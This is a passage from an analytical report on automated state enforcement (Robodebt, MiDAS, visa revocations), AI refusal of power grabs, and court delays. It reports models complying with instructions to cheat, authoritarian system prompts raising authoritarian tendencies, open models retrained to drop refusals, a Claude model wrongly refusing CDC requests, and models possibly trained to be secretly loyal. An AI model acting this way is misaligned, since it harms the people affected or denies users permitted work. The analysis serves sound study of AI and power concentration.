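From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia used an automated process known as Robodebt to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government took a person's income from tax records, averaged it over the fortnights in the period, and compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference or owe a debt.

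Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and spent the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The average for the whole year is A$500 a fortnight, so the calculation would wrongly show A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits.

The government used this method to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied only on averaging. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes a royal commission's account of how this happened. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the law concerned what people had actually earned each fortnight. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and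 stated that no new legislation was required. An administrative tribunal then rejected averaging in many cases, but the government kept using it.

Victims brought a class action in November 2019 and settled in 2021 for A$112 million on top of refunds. The judge saw little evidence at that point that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission then published thousands of documents and concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. It expects the last payments in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

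Michigan automated even more of the process. MiDAS, the state's software for unemployment benefits, flagged a discrepancy, generated a questionnaire, used a logic tree to decide whether the person had committed fraud, and began collecting the money, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. No human took part in the fraud decision, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an appeal in the case. The questionnaires went to online accounts that many people no longer used, and failing to return one led to a finding of fraud. Most people learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal. The state ended their benefits and took money from their wages and tax refunds.

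Michigan's Auditor General reviewed 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports a later, fuller review of 62,784 findings made against 49,910 people between October 2013 and August 2015, when the state switched off automatic fraud decisions. In that review, 85% of the findings were reversed.

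In 2019 a federal appeals court let the victims pursue a claim that the state had taken their property without a fair chance to respond. It rejected their equal protection claim because they had not alleged that anyone deliberately singled them out. But in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Justia, 2023), the same court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the supervisors violated clearly established law.

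The victims did better in the state courts. The State of Michigan (2022) agreed to pay $20 million after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the victims could seek damages under the state constitution. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a court approved the settlement in January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began. The settlement covered only about 3,000 people, partly because an earlier ruling excluded anyone from whom the state first took money before March 2015.

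Both governments saved time by skipping work that a fair process required. Australia did not find out what people had actually earned, and Michigan did not make sure that people could answer an accusation. Current AI could do much of this work. A language model can read payslips, ask follow-up questions and write reasons for each decision, so a government could now run a campaign of similar size with far fewer legal defects. It would still have to wait for people to reply, and it would probably collect much less money, since most of Michigan's accusations were false.

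### Visas and student records

The second Trump administration has used mass enforcement most visibly against foreign students. According to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, this began in mid-March 2025, when DHS compared 1.3 million student visa records with a national crime database that also covers minor infractions, dropped charges and victims of crime. It found about 16,000 matches and cut them to 6,400 by removing false ones. The State Department then revoked about 3,000 visas. DHS also terminated students' records in the database that tracks their permission to study.

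A DHS official testified that staff had reviewed the matches case by case. *Immigration officials used criminal database for student visa terminations* (2025) reports that the project used ten to twenty employees, so each would have had to review 320 to 640 of the 6,400 matches in a few weeks. Akshar Patel, one of the students who sued, had been charged with reckless driving, but the charge was dismissed. According to the University of Wisconsin's *Feds reveal how immigration squad targeted thousands of foreign students*, the judge said the government could have written to the universities and suggested that they check the matched students.

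This was ordinary database matching. Accounts of a related programme, "Catch and Revoke", mention AI. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* summarises a March 2025 Axios report that officials would use AI to search student visa holders' social media for sympathy with Hamas. It is unclear how much AI contributed in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) describes court documents according to which DHS investigated particular people, wrote a report on each and sent suitable cases to the State Department, which decided whether to act.

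After dozens of lawsuits, DHS restored the students' records on 25 April 2025. On 22 May, a judge barred DHS nationwide from terminating the records again or trying to deport the affected students. But as AIP notes, the State Department did not restore the visas. It revoked more than 100,000 visas in 2025, including 8,000 held by students.

The statutes explain much of the difference. The State Department may revoke a visa "at any time", and Congress has barred courts from reviewing the decision unless the government is trying to deport the person solely because of the revocation. A student inside the country may therefore have to risk deportation to challenge a revocation. *Motion for Amended Preliminary Injunction* (Bates, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a court filing for some of the students, argues that the statute covers only decisions about individual visas, not mass cancellations by subordinate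 officials.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* reports that Judge Saris let a similar challenge continue because it attacked the policy of revoking visas over database matches rather than any single revocation. The PIE News' *US court rejects Trump bid to dismiss lawsuit over visa revocations* (2026) dates the ruling to March 2026, about a year after the revocations.

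These revocations are probably the closest example so far of fast mass enforcement within existing powers. But to remove someone whose visa has been revoked, DHS still has to start proceedings, and an immigration judge has to decide whether the person must leave. In one case, the State Department revoked the visa of a Turkish graduate student who had co-written a newspaper article criticising her university's response to the war in Gaza. Officers arrested her, but an immigration judge later ended the proceedings because DHS had not proved that she was removable.

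Courts have been much less tolerant where the government targeted people for their opinions. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* (2025) covers Judge Young's finding, after a trial, that the policy of arresting and deporting foreign students for their views burdened free speech. He also found it arbitrary because the government was using immigration law in a way nobody had before. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, he set the policy aside in January 2026. The appeals court suspended an extra measure that would have let members of two academic associations quickly challenge changes to their immigration status. ACLU's *AAUP v. Rubio* shows that lawyers were still filing arguments in the appeal that August.

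Later that month another judge ruled that the laws the administration had used against students for pro-Palestinian advocacy were unconstitutional, according to *Judge deals blow to Trump moves to deport pro-Palestinian activists* (Raymond, 2026). In a third case, three unions accuse the State Department and DHS of monitoring social media for particular viewpoints. EFF (2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss their lawsuit on 1 October.

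These rulings show that claims of political targeting can succeed, although they are hard to win in an ordinary criminal case. In Judge Young's case, academic groups challenged a whole policy, and the government had openly described the opinions it was looking for. O'Keefe's system would be harder to challenge because the government could cite a real offence in every case and never mention opinions.

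### Errors, capacity and fairness

Every large campaign described here ended up in court, which may be a reason to doubt that automated enforcement is a route to power. Mass errors leave many people angry about the same thing. But some campaigns were stopped much sooner than others. DHS reversed the terminations of student records within weeks, while Michigan's automatic fraud decisions lasted 22 months and Robodebt lasted 52. The students had universities behind them and could find lawyers quickly, whereas many of the people in Michigan did not know that the state had accused them of anything. A ruler trying to seize power quickly might accept the risk of paying compensation a decade later.

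Backlash also depends on whether the system makes errors. Robodebt and MiDAS became scandals because governments demanded money that people did not owe. The public might have supported an accurate system that found only people who had cheated, even if officials had ignored the same offences among their friends. Better AI would therefore remove one of the main reasons earlier schemes failed. It would also make an honest scheme much fairer to the people it affects.

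The shortage of judges, officers and cells is a more lasting limit, at least on imprisonment and deportation. It does little to protect anyone who needs a visa, a benefit, a licence or a government contract. It also limits intimidation less than punishment, because a few well-publicised arrests can silence many people who are never arrested. Judge Young's ruling concerned this effect on academics. But frightening people does not by itself give someone control of a state, and an opposition party with safe seats and its own money would be much harder to intimidate than a student on a visa.

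The best argument for automated enforcement is that discretion gives officials arbitrary power, because an official who can ignore an offence can also threaten to stop ignoring it. If a system really applied the tax laws equally to the president's donors and critics, the president would be less able to threaten critics with selective enforcement. Rozenshtein accepts that an algorithm that treats identical violations the same way could satisfy equal protection better than fallible officials do, and might be more accurate.

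However, consistent enforcement would also remove the mercy that officials show when a law produces a harsh result. Enforcement also stays consistent only as long as the people who run the system want it to. They can exclude a group from the search, raise the threshold for one kind of offence or send only some of the results to prosecutors, and each case that reaches a court will still look correct. An outside auditor could test for this by running the system on a sample that included the government's allies, but would need access to both the system and the record of what officials did with its results.

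## Whether AI systems would refuse to take part

Takeovers and purges have always needed many people to carry them out, some of whom could have refused. If AI systems do the same work, that check remains only if the systems or the companies that supply them would refuse.

### Officials who said no, and officials who didn't

In September 1972 John Dean, the White House counsel, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of several hundred people he wanted investigated. They worked for or supported George McGovern, President Nixon's opponent in that year's election. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing with it. Walters locked it in his safe and gave it to congressional staff the following year. The White House wanted much the same campaign of selective enforcement that O'Keefe imagines for AI, and it failed because it depended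 on two men who would not cooperate.

O'Keefe and colleagues explain why officials sometimes resist. The law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, and a later president's Justice Department may prosecute them if they agree. They also have their own moral and political commitments. O'Keefe adds that subordinates lack many of the legal protections a president has, so carrying out an unlawful order can be riskier than giving one. An official who is afraid to refuse can still talk to a journalist. Insiders exposed the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib.

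These incentives are much less effective when an order looks lawful. In April 1933, two weeks after the Enabling Act, Hitler's cabinet used its new powers to pass a law removing Jewish and politically unwanted civil servants. Officials across Germany sent colleagues questionnaires about their ancestry, sorted the answers and issued the dismissals. Few refused. Nobody expected to be prosecuted for applying a published law, and refusing would have been a breach of duty.

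A president can also weaken officials' incentives to refuse. A pardon removes the threat of federal prosecution. A favourable opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit whose advice the executive branch treats as binding, has nearly the same effect. O'Keefe and colleagues think administrations increasingly use such opinions to shield legally doubtful actions. Officials in Schedule Policy/Career posts can also be fired at will.

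An AI system has no career to protect and can't go to prison. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, agencies will buy systems optimised for obedience and built to keep government secrets, so the systems wouldn't refuse orders or leak information. The researchers suspect that officials would then give AI the most controversial work.

### Tests of how models respond

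Language models refuse some requests because their developers train them to. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with people. In its main task, reporting a higher die roll earned more money, whether or not the report was true. Participants wrote instructions for an agent, either another person or a language model, that would report the rolls. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, fewer than half of the human agents complied, while the models complied in most cases. Adding a specific prohibition to the prompt reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't end it.

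Participants also cheated more through a machine when they could give it a general goal, such as making money, without explicitly telling it to lie. A ruler who tells a system to "improve compliance" in opposition districts could benefit from the same vagueness.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and lying about dice is very different from taking over a state. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant. It tested 24 models, half from American and half from Chinese developers, on 576 requests for help in shifting power. It also included 192 control requests that shifted no power but that models tend to refuse for other reasons.

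| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| User gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| User takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| User takes power from an individual | 13.8% |
| User takes power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

A low refusal rate isn't always a failing. The requests covered workplaces and markets as well as government, and there is nothing wrong with helping a company win a licence that a competitor now holds. The results for requests about whole societies are more worrying, since the models gave at least some help with nearly 59% of them. But the requests named no means, so a model could answer a request about dominating a country with advice on winning elections. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning and sent each request only once. Models that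 reason before answering might refuse more often or less often, and a determined user would retry a refused request.

Two findings matter more for a lawful takeover than the overall averages. First, the refusal rate depends heavily on the size of the target. A ruler's staff would rarely need to ask a model for help disempowering a society. They would ask for a dismissal notice for one commissioner or a summary of one critic's tax records, and models refused requests aimed at an individual only about a seventh of the time. Second, average refusal of the power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% across models, so a government that can choose its supplier can avoid most refusals.

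Models refused more often when the request came from an AI agent, and for power grabs the odds of refusal roughly doubled. This could make a power grab somewhat harder in an automated bureaucracy, where agents would pass much of the work to other agents. The obstacle would be easy to remove, though, because whoever sets up the agents decides how they introduce themselves.

Martorell and colleagues gave every model the same neutral system prompt, the standing instructions an operator writes before users begin typing. A government running its own system would write those instructions itself. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that audits models for authoritarian tendencies, found that a simple authoritarian system prompt greatly increased those tendencies and that only two of 17 models were robust to it. A model's country of origin did not predict how authoritarian it was. An agency could go further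 with an open model such as Llama, which it can retrain until the refusals disappear.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey the law even when their users don't want them to. Before acting, an agent would check whether the action broke core parts of constitutional or criminal law, and would refuse if it did. Older proposals of this kind needed programmers to translate statutes into code. Current models can read the statutes, so a developer could train a model to reason about whether an action is legal.

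A law-following system would be valuable because it would not falsify a vote count or hack a rival politician, and a president's promise of a pardon would not make it less careful. It would also restore the kind of refusal that, in Schneider's view, made German officials likely to resist an open coup.

It is harder to decide what an AI system should refuse to do when the law is uncertain. A system that applied the law as it stood in March 2025 would have refused to process Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal, which the Supreme Court later held to be lawful. A system that accepted any serious legal argument would have processed it, but would also have processed the "Article II" firings that district courts have since rejected. Choosing between these approaches partly means deciding how much power a president should have while cases are in court.

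It also matters whose reading of the law the system follows. If it defers to the Office of Legal Counsel, the president's own lawyers can change its behaviour with a memo. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether that office needs reform to stop biased opinions from approving harmful uses of AI. The system could instead try to predict what a court would decide. That would make it more independent of the president, but it would have to guess where no court had ruled. It could also rely on its own legal judgement, which comes from the company that trained it.

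Selective enforcement raises a different problem, because the motive is what makes it unlawful. Suppose an official gives a system 500 tax files and asks for evidence of fraud. Each search is legal, and the files may not show that all 500 people donated to the opposition. The official could hide even more by splitting a plan among several agents. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest research into whether government AI could report to Congress automatically in appropriate cases. Such reports would make up for some of the leaks that are lost when AI replaces human staff.

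### Refusing lawful orders

Even an AI system that followed the law perfectly would not stop a takeover in which every step is legal. O'Keefe concedes that such systems cannot prevent the use of loopholes, "because they remain legal by definition", and that clever AI will be good at finding them. A law-following system would have helped József Szájer draft Hungary's constitution in 2011. If it had accepted the Enabling Act as valid, it would also have sent out the German questionnaires in 1933, behaving about as well as most officials of the time.

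Davidson and colleagues want rules that do more than require AI systems to follow the law. The rules would also forbid government AI from serving partisan interests and prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. They recommend that developers write such rules into their contracts with governments and into model specifications, the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave.

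Some developers already have rules of this kind. The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 absolutely prohibits Claude from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to judge whether someone's use of power is legitimate by considering whether they gained it by a fair process or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they act openly. The reasoning is that power grabs used to need the help of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, who could refuse, and that Claude's refusal should now serve the same purpose. The constitution also says that Claude can support checks and balances even when the law does not require them, a commitment that law-following AI lacks.

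OpenAI's Model Spec is narrower. It prohibits using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. These rules are closer to a list of forbidden uses than to a test of whether someone holds power legitimately. That makes them easier to apply, but also more likely to allow a takeover that doesn't resemble any of the listed uses.

Anthropic's test gives no obvious answer about Hungary. Orbán's party had won its majority in a free election, but it rushed the debate and limited what later governments could do. A model would have had to decide whether this was bad enough to justify refusing to help an elected majority. El Salvador's abolition of presidential term limits in one day looks worse by the same test, but a refusal there would have set an American company's judgement against a president whom most voters supported.

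Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the main objection in February 2026, when he accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can't remove the staff who write a model's constitution the way they can remove a president. Models also make mistakes. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic arranged for the agency to use a suitable model. A rule about political legitimacy would probably produce more such mistakes than a rule about diseases, because people disagree more about legitimacy.

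Supporters of such refusals can reply that a refusal doesn't overrule anyone, because the government keeps all its legal powers and can give the work to its own staff or to another supplier. This is true as long as there are other suppliers, but then the refusal offers little protection, because the government can easily get around it. If the government could not get around it, the refusal would in effect be a veto.

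Another reply is that unelected officials, such as Walters, have always refused orders, and that people usually admire them for it afterwards. But Walters decided about one list, and his superiors could have replaced him, whereas a model's refusal would apply in every office that used it. Davidson and colleagues give another reason to be wary of leaving this judgement to companies: a developer's leaders could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and outsiders might not be able to detect it. A published constitution and independent audits would make such loyalty harder to hide, but they would not give the company a mandate. O'Keefe therefore wants Congress to assess the "character" of powerful government systems before approving them, much as the Senate assesses nominees.

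### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

The clearest test so far of a supplier's refusal began in autumn 2025. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department then told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

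The department was in effect asking for a supplier that would allow any legal use, and the department would be the first to judge what was legal. Anthropic objected to making legality the only limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a safety concern that has little to do with the concentration of power.

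The department also had practical reasons for its demand. Officials told Axios that the military could not argue with a company about individual uses (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). An under secretary later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military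 contractors could no longer do any business with the company.

Eight civilian agencies issued orders to comply, most of them within hours. The court later held those orders unlawful. Officials would rarely have moral objections to switching off a chatbot, but the episode shows how fast an unlawful order can move through a bureaucracy staffed by humans.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked both the risk label and Trump's ban, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 27 August she issued a final ruling for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The record contained no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model once the department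 had installed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the under secretary who had written its justification emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose another supplier.

The other case went against Anthropic. Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military technology during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could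 make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Lin's ruling remains in effect alongside that decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

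Meanwhile the department found other suppliers. When the dispute began, Claude was the only model available on its classified systems. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the department's unclassified systems. On 1 May, nine weeks after Trump's ban, the department announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop (2026). A New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald gives the agreed standard as "any lawful use", which Anthropic had resisted. OpenAI and Google signed, although employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

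A supplier may have more power if its product is clearly better than the alternatives, because a ruler would find it harder to do without. In April, while the government was defending the ban in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. But Davidson and colleagues think a company's own executives would be most dangerous in a market with a single leader.

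Anthropic's two restrictions would have been a fairly weak check even if the department had accepted them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. Davidson and colleagues count technically enforced terms of service among the few safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone, but Anthropic's terms had no such enforcement.

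Refusals trained into the model would be harder to evade, because a deployed model does not change until someone replaces it, and it can refuse even if its developer knows nothing about the request. It is unclear how far Anthropic's rules on legitimacy apply here, because its constitution covers the models it sells to the public and says that specialised models may not fully fit it. The department tests each new version before using it and would probably notice if the model kept refusing. If the September ruling stands, the department could then lawfully exclude the supplier for those refusals.

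## Courts when the government acts faster than judges

If neither officials nor AI systems refuse an order, a court can still block it. But a judge can act only after someone sues, and usually has to hear both sides. A government that can carry out the order in a few days may finish before any court rules on whether the order is legal.

### Three meanings of "lawful"

People call a government action lawful in three different situations. In the first, a court has upheld it, as the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter. In the second, no court has reviewed it yet. In the third, no court can review it, because Congress has barred review, the law leaves the choice entirely to an official, or nobody has the right to sue.

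Courts have yet to issue final rulings on much of what the US executive has done since January 2025. Lawfare's *Trump Administration Litigation Tracker*, which covers actions related to national security, lists 371 active challenges and 40 suits that trial judges have finally decided, 24 for the government and 16 against. Other actions never reach a judge. Hart-Curran and Kranz knew of no lawsuit against the Justice Department's removal of its rules on discriminatory effects, although they think the department stretched the exemption it used.

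Delay can also prevent courts from ever reviewing an action. The appeals court dismissed the challenge to the EPA's interim rule for steelworks a year after the lawsuit began, holding that it could give no meaningful relief even if the agency had broken the law.

An unlawful step is unlawful from the day an official takes it, even if no judge says so for a year. But police officers, banks and civil servants must decide that day whether to go along, and they normally treat a government's action as valid until a court blocks it. In a takeover lasting two months, courts would probably reach a final judgment on almost none of the steps. Supporters could call the whole takeover lawful, but for most steps this would mean only that no court had ruled. Some steps would later turn out to be lawful, as Slaughter's dismissal did. Others would not, but by then the new rulers might have replaced the judges,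 as El Salvador's assembly did on its first day.

### The stages of a challenge

To challenge a government action in court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury that the action caused and that a court order could remedy. Maryland and other states won an injunction against the mass dismissal of probationary employees in 2025, but an appeals court overturned it because the states lacked standing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026). O'Keefe and colleagues point out that victims of an AI agent might also not know whom to sue, because the agent might act online without revealing that it works for the government.

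Plaintiffs also have to bring the right kind of case. On 15 March 2025, five Venezuelans sued to stop the government from deporting them under a wartime law of 1798. Judge James Boasberg blocked the deportations that day, according to Just Security's litigation tracker. The Supreme Court later cancelled his order, ruling that the men should have filed habeas petitions, which challenge a person's detention.

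The quickest remedy is a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until the judge can hold a full hearing. It normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends, so it is harder to get. The plaintiffs must show that they will probably win and that without it they would suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge also weighs the harm to the government and the public interest.

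The losing side can appeal and ask for a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal. If the government gets a stay, it can resume the policy before any court has finally decided whether the policy is lawful. Final judgment comes after both sides have presented their evidence and arguments, and the loser can appeal again.

The unions' case against the probationary dismissals, before Judge William Alsup in San Francisco, went through nearly all these stages.

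| Stage | Date in 2025 | Days after filing |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit filed | 19 February | 0 |
| Temporary restraining order | 28 February | 9 |
| Injunction ordering reinstatement | 13 March | 22 |
| Supreme Court stay | 8 April | 48 |
| Final judgment | 12 September | 205 |

How long a case lasts matters less than which side the temporary orders favor. Trump's order restricting citizenship by birth was in court for 17 months before the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in June 2026, but lower courts kept it from taking effect throughout. *An interim docket with long-term effects* describes a similar case about the National Guard. A judge in Chicago blocked its deployment in Illinois on 9 October 2025, the Supreme Court refused to lift the order on 23 December, and eight days later Trump gave up the deployment. In Alsup's case, by contrast, a stay blocked reinstatement for five months,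 so the government had in practice already got what it wanted by the time it lost.

### How often court orders held

*Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026), a review of court records for the Associated Press, reports more than 700 lawsuits against the second Trump administration. Its figures imply that judges at least temporarily blocked the government in about 250 of them during the first 15 months. Challengers often win at first. Education Week (2025) tracked 54 education cases that had produced at least one ruling. Challengers had won the first round in 36, and higher courts had blocked the lower courts' orders in eight.

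The government does much better at the Supreme Court. Davis's *Introducing the Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack* reports that it obtained relief in 90% of its emergency applications in the term that ended in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* counts 21 favourable orders out of 27 (78%) for a slightly later period. Both rates overstate how fragile court orders are, because the government chooses which defeats to take to the Supreme Court and takes only a minority of them.

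The Congressional Research Service identified 34 cases in which judges blocked a federal policy nationwide between January and June 2025, and checked a year later what had happened to them.

| Position in June 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nationwide injunction still in effect | 14 |
| Order for a nationwide class in effect instead | 2 |
| A court had struck down the policy itself | 3 |
| Case dropped after the government agreed to stop | 4 |
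| Order narrowed to the plaintiffs | 2 |
| Order suspended | 3 |
| Order overturned | 5 |
| Case dropped for another reason | 1 |

The courts' record is fairly strong. In 23 of the 34 cases, the policy or the disputed part of it was still blocked, struck down or abandoned.

It is weaker in the areas that matter most for a fast takeover. The Supreme Court suspended orders in at least seven of these cases at some stage, not counting the citizenship cases. Three of the seven concerned mass dismissals or layoffs, and a fourth concerned whether Department of Government Efficiency staff could access Social Security records.

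### Whether officials obey

A court order protects people only if officials follow it. Thanawala found that judges had ruled that the administration violated an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had blocked its actions. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in a full term of any other recent president. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 cases. In 15 of the 31, a higher court let the policy go ahead, limited the judge's response to the violation, or both. The White House says that it complies with lawful rulings and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones. But a party that thinks an order is wrong normally has to obey it until a higher court lifts it.

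Government lawyers have usually argued about what an order meant. In one case, a judge barred the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from making disaster relief depend on a state's help with immigration enforcement. DHS kept the condition in some grants but wrote that it would apply only if a higher court overturned the order. The judge called this "ham-handed" and found that DHS had violated his order.

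Violations are also common in individual immigration cases. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* counts at least 740 detention cases that raised concerns about noncompliance, but that number doesn't show how common violations are without the total number of cases. In New Jersey, where a total is available, a senior Justice Department official's review found 52 violations across 547 cases, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. They included a missed bond hearing, transfers out of the state and one deportation, all against court orders.

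Judges can respond by calling officials to testify. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, ordered the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement to explain in person why a detainee had not had a hearing, and the government released the man. Just Security recommends this method to other judges. It works because senior officials dislike answering questions under oath, but a judge cannot do it for thousands of cases at once.

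### Trump v. CASA

In *Trump v. CASA*, decided on 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court limited how many people an injunction can protect. Several judges had blocked the citizenship order for everyone in the country. The Court held that Congress had not authorised injunctions broader than necessary to give complete relief to the plaintiffs in each case. It did not then decide whether the order was constitutional.

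A government that acts quickly could benefit from this rule. If an agency unlawfully dismisses 5,000 people and 50 of them sue, an order that covers only the plaintiffs leaves the other 4,950 out of work. The government could lose every case, decline to appeal and keep applying the policy to everyone who had not sued. The Supreme Court would then never get the chance to stop it. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor called the decision an open invitation to bypass the Constitution.

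However, the Court left open other ways to get broad orders against a policy. *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) argues that the administration has made the decision sound far broader than it was. A state may need a policy blocked everywhere to get complete relief, for example because people move in from other states. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the order covers the whole class. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a court can also set aside a rule, which normally means the agency can't enforce it against anyone.

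Challengers to the citizenship order soon won injunctions for nationwide classes. Forming a class can also be quick. Judge Boasberg provisionally certified one on the day the Venezuelans sued. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that events have disproved the dissenters' specific predictions. The Congressional Research Service's figures mostly support this. Five injunctions were eventually overturned, and *CASA* was part of the reason for only one.

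Judges have issued fewer nationwide injunctions since the decision, 16 in a year compared with 34 in the five months before it. Part of the reason is that Trump also issued fewer executive orders, 104 compared with 164. The ratio fell from about one injunction for every five executive orders to one for every six or seven. This ratio is only a rough guide, because many injunctions concern other kinds of action.

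The alternatives also have limits. Justice Alito warned judges not to approve nationwide classes too easily, and Bloomberg Law's *Post-CASA, Class Injunctions Face Heavy Burdens* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court added further obstacles that January. The APA applies to agencies but not to the president personally. It also excludes decisions that the law leaves entirely to an agency and those Congress has made unreviewable. A president who wanted to keep a policy from being set aside would therefore rely on powers the APA doesn't cover.

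### Dismissing 5,000 people

Suppose an agency wants to dismiss 5,000 people and its staff can process 100 a day. At the end of day 10, a court orders the agency to stop. By then it has dismissed 1,000 people, and the other 4,000 keep their jobs. If the agency instead automates the work and finishes in one day, it will have dismissed all 5,000 nine days before the order.

The share of staff dismissed before the court acts is the court's delay divided by the time the agency needs to dismiss everyone, up to a maximum of 100%. If the court took five days instead of ten, the slow agency would have dismissed 10% of its staff by then. The automated agency would already have dismissed everyone, and even an order after twelve hours would come too late for half its staff.

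This assumes that each dismissal takes effect immediately. If the law requires 30 days' notice, the agency can send all 5,000 notices in one day, but everyone is still employed when the court's order arrives on day 10. Automation lets the agency finish the dismissals before the court acts only where officials can dismiss people without notice, as they can with employees in the new Schedule Policy/Career.

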